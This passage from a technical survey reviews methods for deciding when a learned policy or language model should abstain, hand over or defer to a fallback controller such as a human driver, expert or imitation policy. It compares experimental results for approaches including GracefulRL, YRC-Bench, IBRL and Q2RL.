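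Results conflict on whether a single model can be trained for several levels of caution. This worked for Arora and colleagues, but when Mohamadi and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems, changing the stated penalty moved the abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with a range of 34 points across separately trained models. The two groups used different objectives, which may explain the conflicting results, but nobody seems to have tested this.

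### Separating confidence from the decision

Che and colleagues propose training the model without an option to abstain, so that it cannot learn to abstain every time. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and its reward depends on both the correctness of the answer and the accuracy of the reported confidence. After training, the system shows an answer only if the reported confidence is above a threshold. With this method, the share of questions their smaller model answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, while accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent.

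Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with a similar method, RLCR, and found that GracefulRL gave more correct answers at the same error rate with both models. The comparison may overstate GracefulRL's advantage. RLCR gives correctness and calibration equal weight, and by Che and colleagues' formula this makes the incentive to be correct twice the reported confidence, on a scale where a plain reward for correctness provides an incentive of 1. The smaller model reported confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so it had at most 40 per cent of the plain reward's incentive. Che and colleagues give correctness double weight, and a comparison with that version would be a harder test for GracefulRL.

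Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. They used a 14-billion-parameter model, larger than any in the GracefulRL experiments. On one set of trivia questions, replacing a filter based on the model's own confidence with the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. Three changes to ordinary reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain across three seeds. On a second question set, even the selector scored worse than always abstaining, so its judgement didn't transfer reliably.

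When a model abstains, the system can also send the question to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each logic puzzle down a chain of five models, from the most cautious to the least, until one answered. The chain got 88.1 per cent right with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) notes that most such systems choose a model before work starts or after a complete answer, and few let a model hand over partway through.

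Some researchers teach models when to hand over using examples instead of reward. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) trains a model on worked calculations of the expected cost of acting. The model chose correctly every time when the prompt stated how accurate its predictions were, but only about 84 per cent of the time when it had to judge that accuracy itself.

*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) trains a separate router to decide when a cheap model should hand an unfinished task to a stronger one. The router learned from recorded attempts in which another system had marked a range of suitable handover points. With the router, the models solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 137 when the handover came at a fixed step, at similar cost. When the stronger model took over failing attempts at the marked points, it often completed the task, but nearby points could work just as well.

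## Training a separate policy to decide who acts

A system can use a third policy, trained only to assign control, to decide which controller acts at each step, as TACIT-Switch does. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a policy can approach the best possible switching if it can train with both controllers. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case in which the fallback controller is absent during training. Both papers penalise use of the fallback, since it may be a person whose time is expensive. Both also keep the two controllers fixed while the switch learns, whereas Xie and colleagues trained their switch and their learned policy together.

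### Separating the driver from the road

Balazadeh and colleagues use the example of a car that a machine and a human take turns driving. Each time step has two layers. In the switching layer, the switch looks at the state and at who drove last, then picks a driver. In the action layer, that driver steers and the car moves to a new state. The switch tries to minimise the expected total of three costs over an episode of *L* steps:

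$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[c_e(s_t,a_t)+c_c(d_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $c_e$ is the cost of what happens on the road, $c_c$ is the cost of giving control to driver $d_t$, and $c_x$ is the cost of changing drivers. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), begins with the easier case in which the human's policy is known.

A general-purpose learning algorithm would treat "let the human drive" as a single action and estimate which state tends to follow it. That estimate combines how the human steers with what each steering action leads to. The two-layer version also records the steering action, so it can estimate the two separately. If the machine steers left and hits a stone, the record improves the estimate of what steering left does there, whoever is driving.

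The charges also keep small changes in the estimates from making control flip back and forth. In one simulation, human control costs 0.2 per step and each change of driver costs 0.1. The human's advantage at a step is how much human driving would reduce the road cost now and all costs later. If the machine was driving, the human takes over only when this advantage exceeds 0.3. If the human was already driving, an advantage above 0.1 is enough to continue, because handing back would also cost 0.1. Between these two values, the current driver keeps control.

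### Exploring through optimism

The switch starts with no information about either driver or the road. The algorithm, UCRL2-MC, counts what each driver does in each state and what follows each action, then turns the counts into estimated probabilities. It builds a *confidence set* around each estimate, containing all the probabilities that are still plausible given the data. The set's width shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations roughly halve it.

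Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each driver it assumes the most favourable probabilities in the confidence sets, then picks the driver with the lower cost under those assumptions. Suppose the human has driven in heavy traffic only twice and hit a stone both times. The confidence set still allows for the human being a careful driver, so the human gets another turn. If the results stay bad, the set narrows until the human looks worse than the machine even under the most favourable probabilities left in it.

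Training a separate switching policy addresses a weakness of Q-value comparison, which may never try an action whose value the critic underestimates. But the switching policy learns by putting an unproven driving policy in control, which could be dangerous on a road, though it is harmless in a simulation.

Balazadeh and colleagues measure regret against the best switching policy computable with full knowledge of the drivers and the road. They prove that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of steps only about doubles this bound, so the bound on average regret per step roughly halves. Regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps is called *sublinear*. A fixed driver who is worse than the best combination has the same average regret in every episode, so total regret grows in proportion to the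 number of episodes.

The guarantee is relative to the best possible switching between the two available drivers. If neither can drive on ice, even a switching policy with zero regret would crash there. The bound also doesn't limit how badly any single early episode can go.

### Light and heavy traffic

The simulated road has three lanes, and each episode lasts ten steps. The penalty is 0 for a clear road cell, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. Balazadeh and colleagues trained the machine driver only on roads that began without cars. Their human driver is also simulated. It adds random noise to the penalty of each of the three cells ahead and steers toward the cell with the lowest total.

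The noise has a size of 2 in the main experiment. If this is the standard deviation and the noise on each cell is independent, the simulated human picks grass over clear road about a quarter of the time but almost never picks a car over clear road. The human is therefore clumsy on a quiet road, where the machine is close to ideal, but reliable in traffic and better than the machine when traffic is heavy.

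The switch learned to use this difference. Later in the 20,000 episodes, it left the machine in control when traffic was light and gave control to the human when traffic grew heavier. It used the human more often in heavy traffic when human control and changes of driver carried no penalty. With the penalties above, switching to the human for one step and back incurs a total of 0.4, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of hitting a car by more than 4 percentage points (when the alternative is clear road).

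UCRL2, the general-purpose algorithm that merges the two layers, did about as well on this task as the two-layer algorithm. There was no theoretical reason to expect the two-layer algorithm to do better, since with three actions and two drivers the leading term of its bound is about 22 per cent larger than UCRL2's.

The separation helps when the same algorithm serves several pairs of drivers. Each human needs a personal switching policy, but steering has the same effect on the road for all of them, so the algorithm can share what it learns about that effect across pairs. For ten pairs on this road, with about 1,900 states, the two-layer bound is about 43 per cent of UCRL2's, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the matching simulation, with ten human drivers of different skill and 5,000 episodes, sharing clearly lowered regret. Sharing also helped with 3 to 100 pairs of agents on RiverSwim,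 a standard test in which a swimmer should always head right.

Learning about the road takes far more data than learning about a driver, because there are many possible next states and only three steering actions. By the paper's formula, after 1,000 episodes and at 90 per cent confidence, a driver must visit a state about 40 times before any possible behaviour can be ruled out for that driver. The corresponding number for ruling out any possibility about which state follows an action is about 690. A car manufacturer with many customers could collect those visits much faster than a single driver.

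The proof assumes that the drivers behave the same way in every episode. It can cover a person who reacts slowly just after taking over, if the algorithm keeps separate counts for those moments, but not a learned policy that is still training. With such a policy, the confidence sets would keep narrowing around out-of-date behaviour. The two layers should limit this problem, because the counts about the road stay valid and a designer could discard only those about the policy. Balazadeh and colleagues leave joint training to future work, along with tests on real people and on continuous states.

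### Paying an expert by the step

Danesh and colleagues consider an agent that has mastered its training tasks and then faces unfamiliar ones, where an expert can help. At each step, the switch can give control to the expert or take it back. Its inputs are the state and the learned policy's internal signals. It has no information about the expert, including which action the expert would take, so it cannot compare the Q-values of the two proposed actions.

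Each step under the expert costs a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, $\bar R$:

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R$$

Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so $\bar R$ is 0.2. The learned policy earns 4 alone, and a good switch earns 9 while using the expert for ten steps. After the charge, the returns are:

| α | Learned policy alone | Expert alone | Good switch |
|---|---|---|---|
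| 0 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

If using the expert carries no penalty and the expert is better in every state, the switch should always defer to it. Once each step under the expert carries a penalty, good performance alone doesn't justify using the expert on a large share of steps. The switch should defer only where the expert's action raises the expected return, net of later penalties, by more than the penalty for that step. Unlike the reduced reward in Xie and colleagues' robot, this penalty applies even on steps that earn no reward.

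Because users may value an expert's time differently, Danesh and colleagues tested six values of α, from one sixth to 1, and combined the returns into one score. The formula has no penalty for changing controllers, so it does not discourage rapid switching.

### Rehearsing without the expert

A designer who can't call the expert during training still has to choose between candidate switches, for example by setting how unsure the learned policy must be before it yields. Danesh and colleagues do this by simulating the novice and expert on the training tasks. They train a weaker version of the learned policy to act as the novice, and use the fully trained policy as the expert because it is good at those tasks. The switch that scores best in this simulation is then used with the real expert.

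Danesh and colleagues made the weakened novice by halving the policy's training for grid worlds and video games, and by using 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for robot-arm tasks. The weakened novice's score on the training tasks had to be at most half the full policy's score there, and at most five times the full policy's score on the unfamiliar tasks. The method therefore needs some advance knowledge of how badly the full policy will do on unfamiliar tasks. The published results exclude environments where they couldn't meet these conditions, and they report that training with the weakened novice worked poorly in many of those environments.

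Setting a confidence threshold this way could also make the fully trained policy hand over control too rarely. The candidate thresholds come from the weakened novice's confidence scores, and the fully trained policy may have higher confidence in general, including where it is wrong.

### Results in 19 environments

The benchmark, YRC-Bench, takes its name from "yield and request control". The experiments cover 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks, with larger grids, harder levels or unfamiliar objects at test time. All the experts are programs. Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 switching policies using 23 methods, many of them variants of the same idea:

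- Three rules need no training: always use the expert, never use it, or toss a fair coin at each step.
- A tuned random rule calls the expert with a probability chosen in the rehearsal.
- Five confidence rules yield when a score computed from the learned policy's outputs is low, such as the gap between its two most likely actions.
- A novelty detector yields when the situation looks unlike the training data. It comes in versions with different inputs.
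- A reinforcement-learning switch, also with different inputs, trains on the test tasks with the real expert. It breaks the rules on purpose, to estimate how well a switch could do.

No practical method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and the tuned random rule beat more sophisticated methods in several. The random rule's probability can be 0 or 1, so it includes "never" and "always" as special cases. Some of its success may come from getting the overall amount of help right without identifying when help matters.

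Confidence rules significantly outperformed the novelty detector in 10 environments, mostly video games and robot-arm tasks. A situation can look new without being difficult, and asking for help there is wasteful. But the comparison tested only one type of detector, with its default settings. The paper also describes the detector's decision rule inconsistently. In the main text, the detector yields when a state is far from the training data, but in the appendix it yields when the anomaly score is low. This may be a writing error, but if the code follows the appendix, the detector would ask for help in familiar situations.

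In three environments, a practical method matched or came close to the near-optimal switch. In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door in a larger grid than before, a confidence rule matched it. In LavaGap, where one wrong step is fatal, a novelty detector and a confidence rule both came close. Confidence rules also did as well as the near-optimal switch in Climber, a game about climbing past obstacles.

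The robot-arm tasks went much worse. Even the weakest version of the near-optimal switch scored well above the best practical method:

| Robot-arm task | Lead of the near-optimal switch |
|---|---|
| Packing pairs of objects | 13.7% |
| Separating piles | at least 20.9% |
| Assembling kits | at least 30.7% |
| Putting a block in a bowl | at least 35.1% |
| Stacking a pyramid | at least 40.3% |

### Why the gap remains

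The gap could arise because the candidate switches are poor or because the rehearsal leads to the wrong choice among them. To find out which, Danesh and colleagues replaced each part in turn. Choosing among the same candidates with the real expert and the real test tasks helped little, except in two video games. Replacing the candidates with switches trained by reinforcement learning gave large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that the rehearsal works but the candidates are too simple, since most compare a single number with a threshold.

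The replacement test gives good support to the first half of that conclusion. Danesh and colleagues also point out that methods using the rehearsal came first in 14 environments, but this adds little evidence. The list above includes 13 such methods, counting each choice of input separately, and three untrained rules. If all 16 were equally good, one of the 13 would come first in about 15 environments.

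The second half is less certain, because the replacement switches were more flexible and had also trained on the test tasks with the real expert. Either advantage could explain the gains. A fairer test would train the same kind of switch inside the rehearsal, which the benchmark allows but the experiments don't include. Such a switch might learn the weakened novice's particular mistakes and then fail with the real policy, in which case a simple threshold would be safer. The revised paper, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), still separates proposing candidates from choosing among them, as a way to diagnose weak methods.

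In 15 of the 19 environments, switches trained by reinforcement learning did better with the raw observation than with only the learned policy's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that a policy trained only to act alone doesn't develop easily readable signs of its own uncertainty. They recommend raw observations for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, where training with the expert is realistic. Their scores measure only the finished switch, so they don't count how much expert help such an agent would use while learning.

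## Comparing action values with one critic or two in robot manipulation

If a fallback controller is available throughout training, a critic can score its proposed actions directly, so the system needs no separate switch. In robot manipulation, this controller is often a neural network too. A person steers the robot arm through the task a few dozen times, and *behaviour cloning* trains the network to reproduce the person's actions. This *imitation policy* works in situations like those in the demonstrations but often fails in others, and it doesn't improve with practice.

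Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning (IBRL) uses a single critic to compare the Q-values of the two proposed actions. Q2RL, a more recent method, scores each action with a separate critic. Its published results look much better than IBRL's on most tasks, but the methods also differ in the data they need and in how they train the learned policy.

### One critic, used twice

Hu and colleagues published IBRL in November 2023. They train the imitation policy, freeze it, and then start a learned policy with random weights. At each step the robot carries out the proposal with the higher score:

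$$a=\underset{b\,\in\{a^{F},\,a^{L}\}}{\arg\max}\;Q(s,b)$$

The critic's training target makes the same choice between the two proposals in the next state, $a'^{F}$ and $a'^{L}$:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{b\,\in\{a'^{F},\,a'^{L}\}}Q(s',b)$$

With this target, the critic estimates the return from taking an action and then following the combined policy. The reward is sparse (1 for success and 0 otherwise), so Hu and colleagues put the human demonstrations in the replay buffer before training starts.

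Suppose the arm has just grasped a nut that only the imitation policy can fit onto its peg. With this target, the grasp gets credit long before the learned policy can fit the nut.

Hu and colleagues tested the two uses of the imitation policy by removing each in turn on Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Performance fell in both cases, but more when they removed the imitation policy from the training target than when they stopped it from taking control. A designer who adopted only the switching rule would therefore probably lose more of the benefit than one who adopted only the modified training target.

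The hardest of the three real-robot tasks was hanging a cloth on a hook. IBRL succeeded in 85 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 65 per cent for the imitation policy alone and 35 per cent for the better of two rival learning methods. The lead over the rival is convincing, but the lead over the imitation policy is 17 successes to 13. If those two were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. A block-lifting task gives firmer evidence that IBRL improves on the imitation policy. When the block started at the edge of the camera's view, the imitation policy never succeeded and IBRL succeeded in 95 per cent of trials.

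IBRL also worked with a poor fallback controller. Hu and colleagues trained a second imitation policy on slower, less skilled demonstrations, and its success rate was less than half that of the first. IBRL learned more slowly with this policy but reached similar final performance on both simulated tasks. The replay buffer still held the skilled demonstrations, so the test doesn't show whether IBRL would work as well with worse data in the buffer.

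### Good actions that never get tried

A robot that always takes the action with the higher score may never try a good action that the critic underrates. This is called the *masking* problem. For example, suppose the critic correctly scores the imitation policy's action at 0.5, but scores the learned policy's action at 0.4 when it is worth 0.9. The robot then takes the imitation policy's action.

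Hu and colleagues' remedy is to choose at random, with a softmax function that favours the higher score. The learned policy then gets control with probability

$$P(a^{L})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a^{F})-Q(s,a^{L})]\big)}$$

where a larger β makes the choice less random. They set β to 10. In the example the gap is 0.1, so the robot tries the learned policy's action 27 per cent of the time and the critic can soon correct its score. If the gap were 0.5, the robot would try the action about once in 150 visits, so the remedy works much better for small underestimates than for large ones. It also depends on the scale of the reward. In the shadow-mode wall example, where the two actions differ by 5.6 points, a β of 10 would almost never pick the lower-scoring one.

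The random choice, which Hu and colleagues also use in the training target, worked better than the strict comparison when the robot received exact positions as input. With camera images, the random choice wasn't essential, and they kept the strict comparison. They suggest, but didn't test, that updating one Q-value in a deep image-processing network also changes many others, so an underestimate is less likely to persist.

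Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023) had used the same softmax earlier that year in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a policy trained by *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns only from stored actions and rewards. They freeze this policy, add a new one that can learn, and use one critic to choose between them. They also show that the softmax is the rule that maximises the expected Q-value plus a bonus for keeping the choice unpredictable.

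Policy Expansion had the best overall results on 15 simulated maze and running tasks, with five seeds per method. It beat methods including jump-start reinforcement learning, which hands over control once per episode. Unlike in IBRL, the frozen policy in the main version of Policy Expansion proposes no actions for the critic's target. But the learned policy is trained to copy actions drawn from the combined policy, with more weight on those that score well, so it can learn good actions from the frozen policy.

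Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the earlier training are worth keeping. Starting with a new critic greatly reduced learning speed and final performance. Continuing to train the old policy instead of freezing it was also clearly harmful. Discarding the old data mattered less. When one critic scores both proposed actions, it apparently needs some ability to evaluate them from the start.

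### Estimating values from a cloned policy

IBRL's critic starts with random weights and learns the value of the imitation policy's actions mainly from the demonstrations in the buffer. Those demonstrations aren't always available, since a company may supply a trained policy without its training data. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, designed Q2RL for this situation. It estimates Q-values from the imitation policy and a few dozen practice runs.

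The derivation assumes that the policy chooses better actions exponentially more often:

$$\pi^{F}(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q^{F}(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{Z(s)}$$

Here α sets how strongly the choice depends on value, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi^{F}(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^{F}(s,a)}{\alpha}-\log Z(s)$$

The next step is to average both sides over the actions the policy would choose. The average of the left side is minus the policy's *entropy*, H(s), which measures how varied its choices are. The average Q-value is $V^{F}(s)$, the expected return from the state. This gives

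$$\log Z(s)=\frac{V^{F}(s)}{\alpha}+H(s)$$

and substituting it into the equation before removes the unknown Z:

$$Q^{F}(s,a)=V^{F}(s)+\alpha\log\pi^{F}(a\mid s)+\alpha H(s)$$

Dodeja and colleagues set α to 1. They let the imitation policy attempt the task, usually 50 or 100 times, and train a network to predict its return from each state, which supplies $V^{F}$. The other two terms come from the policy's own output. (The formula they print for the log-likelihood of a Gaussian policy lacks a minus sign. Anyone who implemented it as printed would give the least likely actions the highest scores.)

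In this equation, reward affects only $V^{F}(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions within a state depends only on how likely the policy is to choose them. If an imitation policy assigns the highest probability to pushing a peg against the wrong side of a hole, that push gets the highest score.

This flaw matters less because Q2RL uses the frozen estimate only to score the imitation policy's own proposals. For actions drawn from the policy, the last two terms cancel on average, though with a Gaussian policy and a seven-dimensional action they still shift individual scores by about 2 points either way. On the Robomimic tasks each step subtracts 1 point from the return, so the shift equals about two steps. The frozen score is therefore close to a forecast of the return the imitation policy would get if it kept control to the end.

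Dodeja and colleagues also tested a case where the assumption about the policy's choices is false, using a policy that always makes the same choice in a given state and adding random noise to it. On a simulated block-lifting task, success dropped at the start of practice and then recovered. Lifting is the easiest of their Robomimic tasks, so this result may not extend to the others.

### Two critics with different continuation policies

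Q2RL makes two copies of the estimate. One stays frozen and scores the imitation policy's action, while the other trains on every step the robot takes and scores the learned policy's action. The switching rule is

$$a=a^{F}\ \text{if}\ \hat Q^{F}(s,a^{F})>Q^{L}(s,a^{L}),\ \text{otherwise}\ a^{L}$$

$\hat Q^{F}$ estimates the return if the imitation policy acts alone after the current step. Dodeja and colleagues train $Q^{L}$ with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose target assumes that the learned policy acts alone after the current step. Neither score estimates the return of the combined policy, which switches between the two policies.

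The comparison still makes sense, because each score estimates the expected return if one controller kept control until the end. If both scores were exact, choosing the higher one at each step would do at least as well as using either controller alone, because the rule would either stay with the same controller or switch to one with a higher expected return from there.

Such a rule can still miss a solution that needs both controllers, as it would for the robot at the wall. Pipe assembly, one of Dodeja and colleagues' real tasks, looks similar, because the imitation policy mostly grasps the pipe and lines it up, and the learned policy inserts it. Q2RL may succeed at this task because the learned policy also trains to copy the imitation policy. Once the learned policy can both grasp and insert the pipe, its score reflects the whole task.

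With two critics, a uniform overestimate by one no longer cancels out of the comparison. If only the trainable critic scores 50 points too high, the learned policy wrongly gets control wherever its true disadvantage is less than 50 points. The frozen critic's errors also can't be corrected by experience. When the learned policy moves the arm somewhere the imitation policy never went, the frozen critic's score is an extrapolation, and later failures don't change it.

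In Dodeja and colleagues' experiments, the benefits outweighed these risks. Performance was much worse when a single critic scored both proposals. With two critics, initialising the trainable one from the estimate instead of random weights made little difference to success, but the researchers kept this initialisation because it made early behaviour safer.

Starting with a new critic did great harm in Policy Expansion, which seems to conflict with this result. The difference may be that the new critic there had to judge both policies, while Q2RL's frozen critic can already judge the fallback. The benefit may come simply from a reliable forecast of the fallback's return. Using $V^{F}(s)$ alone as Q2RL's frozen score would test this, and would also work with policies that don't provide likelihoods, which Q2RL currently excludes. Dodeja and colleagues don't report such a test.

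### Simulation results with and without demonstrations

Dodeja and colleagues compared Q2RL with their own runs of IBRL, using five seeds. These are success rates at the end of training on tasks where the robot receives exact positions:

| Task | Demonstrations in buffer | Imitation policy | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | No | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Pen | No | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
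| Door | No | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Can | No | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Square | No | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Can | Yes | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Square | Yes | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

In Kitchen, a robot arm has to operate several household objects in one episode. In Pen and Door, a robotic hand turns a pen or opens a door. The task in Can is to place a can in the right bin, and in Square it is to fit a square nut onto a peg.

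Q2RL's large lead on Kitchen comes from a comparison in which IBRL didn't have the demonstrations it was designed to use. Demonstrations counter an untrained critic's early bias towards the learned policy by giving it examples of actions like the imitation policy's leading to success. Without them, IBRL did worse than its fallback controller on every task in the table except Pen. These results are good evidence that Q2RL is better when demonstrations are unavailable, but they don't show that two critics are better in general.

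With demonstrations, the results are mixed. On Square, Q2RL reached 0.60 after 100,000 steps, when IBRL was still at zero, and the two were close at 300,000 steps. By 500,000 steps IBRL led 0.94 to 0.81, a gap larger than the reported uncertainty. Q2RL would therefore be the better choice here if training on a real arm has to be short, but IBRL would do better if a fast simulator allows a longer run.

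The Can result may understate what IBRL can do. In a version of the task with camera images and demonstrations, Dodeja and colleagues' runs of IBRL ended at 0.03, compared with 0.73 for Q2RL. Hu and colleagues had solved Can from images with only ten demonstrations, using an image-processing network they designed for reinforcement learning. Dodeja and colleagues gave both methods the same standard network, which they suggest explains IBRL's failure. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show either method at its best.

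Q2RL wasn't always the best method tested. On Door, WSRL, which continues training a policy learned offline, succeeded every time. According to Dodeja and colleagues, videos show that it exploited the simulator with movements that wouldn't work on a real hand. Success rates in simulation can therefore favour a method that departs from the demonstrations, and they don't reflect the benefit of a fallback controller that keeps behaviour realistic.

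Shen and Sloth (2025) had already questioned IBRL's single critic in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the critic has no data on the imitation policy's actions in unfamiliar states and may rank them below actions from the learned policy that it overrates. They score the imitation policy only on states from the demonstrations, where the critic is more reliable. The imitation policy acts when its average score on those states is higher than the learned policy's average score on states from the replay buffer.

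On a simulated drawer-opening task with a sparse reward, changing only this rule raised the average reward from 683 to 2,475. Replacing only Hu and colleagues' learning algorithm with soft actor-critic raised it almost as much, to 2,150. Neither change made much difference on a simpler bucket-loading task. Each result comes from two seeds, so the experiment supports the diagnosis only weakly.

The new rule also loses the main advantage of Q-value comparison, because the imitation policy's score no longer depends on the robot's current state. Shen and Sloth acknowledge that if the imitation policy handles an unfamiliar state badly, the rule may keep selecting the same bad behaviour.

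### Results on a real arm

Dodeja and colleagues trained both methods on a real robot arm for up to two and a half hours per task. Both had demonstrations in the buffer. The success rates over 20 trials were:

| Task | Imitation policy | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a pipe | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Filling a parts tray | 35% | 0% | 70% |

The methods differed by a single trial on peg insertion. But when the buffer started without demonstrations, IBRL never inserted the peg, while Q2RL still succeeded every time.

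On the longer tasks, the gap of 14 or 15 successes in 20 trials is far too large to come from chance in the trials. It could partly reflect luck in training, because Dodeja and colleagues appear to have trained each method once per task, and they report the best version saved during training. IBRL performed worse than its own fallback controller on both tasks. Dodeja and colleagues attribute this to its single critic, which starts from random weights and rates actions poorly when success is many steps away.

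The tray task also shows how the method behaves when the frozen critic is wrong. The imitation policy had learned with one part in each bin and succeeded 95 per cent of the time in that setting. In the test, each bin held two parts in new positions, and the policy's success rate fell to 35 per cent. Dodeja and colleagues had estimated the policy's returns in the original setting, so the frozen critic was probably much too optimistic about the policy in the new one. Q2RL still doubled the success rate. The trained system used the imitation policy to move between bins and the learned policy to grasp parts from their new positions.

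While learning to insert the peg with IBRL, the arm twice pressed so hard against the board that it shut down with a fault. Q2RL caused no such faults, but two faults are too few to compare the methods' safety confidently. Dodeja and colleagues attribute Q2RL's gentler behaviour to the combination of its switching rule, the trainable critic's starting values and an extra loss that keeps the learned policy close to the imitation policy.

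### The effect of an imitation loss

Q2RL's training loss penalises the learned policy for departing from the imitation policy, while standard IBRL's doesn't. Some of Q2RL's advantage over IBRL could therefore come from the learned policy proposing better actions, rather than from a better way of choosing between the two policies' actions.

There is direct evidence that an imitation loss can matter this much. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended IBRL to simulated teams of two or three robots. Each robot has an imitation policy and a learned policy, and the critics can choose a different controller for each robot. The loss for each state is

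$$g(s)\,\lVert \pi^{L}(s)-\pi^{F}(s)\rVert^{2}$$

where the weight *g* is near 1 if the critics score the imitation policy's action well above the learned policy's, and near 0 in the opposite case. The pull towards the imitation policy therefore fades wherever the learned policy overtakes it.

Adding this loss without changing the switching rule improved the combined policy by about a fifth on two of the four tasks (lifting a package on a beam and pushing a package to a goal). It also helped on a third task but made no clear difference on the easiest.

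The loss matters even more if the learned policy has to act alone after training. In one task, two robots carry a ball through a narrow corridor, and returns closer to zero are better. Without the loss, the combined policy averaged −82 and the learned policies alone averaged −112, though the latter varied widely between seeds. With the loss, both averaged −69. Zhang and colleagues explain that the actor improves by small steps from its own current action. If the imitation policy proposes a quite different action that keeps succeeding, the critic's score for that action rises, but without the loss nothing moves the actor towards it.

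Dodeja and colleagues also ran IBRL with an imitation loss added. This improved IBRL, but it remained well behind Q2RL. They ran this test only without demonstrations, where IBRL is weakest, and they report no version of Q2RL without the loss. A fairer test would give IBRL both the loss and the demonstrations. They note that the loss can sometimes keep Q2RL from reaching perfect success, which may be why IBRL overtook it on Square.

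### How often the fallback acts

The fallback share followed no single pattern in these systems. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it usually started low, rose and then declined. They attribute the low start to the untrained critic scoring the learned policy's actions too highly, an explanation that fits the pattern in shadow mode. The share was still rising when training ended on the cloth-hanging task, and it did not reach zero on any task.

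Dodeja and colleagues measured how often the imitation policy's actions were used on Can and Square. Early in training, Q2RL matched the imitation policy's success rate while using that policy's actions on fewer than half of the steps. In their runs, IBRL used the imitation policy about as often but needed much more training to perform as well. Two systems can therefore use the fallback equally often and have very different success rates, depending on whether they use it at the right points in the task. The evidence about those points comes from representative recordings, and Dodeja and colleagues say that not every run shows the same split between the two policies.

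### Choosing what to imitate

A Q-value comparison can also guide training without deciding who acts. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, published in August 2026, let the learned policy control the robot unless a person steps in. The comparison takes place afterwards. For each state drawn from the replay buffer, the critic scores the recorded action $a^{B}$ and the action the policy would take now. The policy then trains to copy the winner:

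$$a^{*}=\underset{b\,\in\{a^{L},\,a^{B}\}}{\arg\max}\;Q(s,b),\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert \pi^{L}(s)-a^{*}\rVert^{2}$$

The policy moves towards the person's correction only when the correction scores higher than the policy's own action, so it isn't pulled back towards a recorded action it has already surpassed. A scoring error also has a less immediate effect than in IBRL, because it leads to a bad training example instead of a bad movement.

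When the policy's own action scores higher than the recorded one, it becomes the target, so the loss for a deterministic policy is zero and the policy doesn't change. The policy can improve only by learning from recorded actions that score higher than its own, including good ones that exploration noise produces by chance. IBRL's actor can also use the critic's scores to move towards untried actions. This means it can pursue actions that the critic overrates, which Wang and Wang want to avoid.

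On a real task of picking up a USB plug and inserting it into a computer's port, their fastest version reached 99 per cent success after 30 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, an established method that also learns from human corrections, took about five hours to reach 100 per cent. In two simulated tasks, their fastest version reached 99 per cent in 20 to 25 minutes, while HIL-SERL took more than three hours to reach 100 per cent.

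The simulated times aren't fully comparable, because Wang and Wang measure time from the first saved version of the policy for every method except HIL-SERL. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since on peg insertion their method also needed about 4,400 training steps, compared with 100,000. But they changed several things at once. Their policy plans short sequences of actions, and their critic learns from the returns of complete episodes. The effect of the comparison alone is still unknown, and they list the experiments that would isolate it as planned work.

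The comparison could also be wrong because the critic credits each recorded action with everything that happened later in the episode, including any rescue by the person. If the policy jams the plug and the person frees it and completes the insertion, the jamming movement gets credit for the success. The critic may then score that movement above a better one, and the policy would be trained to repeat it.

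## Guarding the value comparison against critic error and sensor noise

IBRL and Q2RL execute whichever action scores higher, even if the difference is tiny or little data supports the score. This is dangerous in a car, because a critic that overrates a turn into traffic can cause a crash the first time that turn is chosen. Self-driving researchers have therefore added confidence tests to the comparison. These tests do little about sensor noise, which can change which action scores higher at every step when the two controllers are almost equally good. Preventing this rapid switching requires a rule about when control may change again.

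### Ten critics and a count of votes

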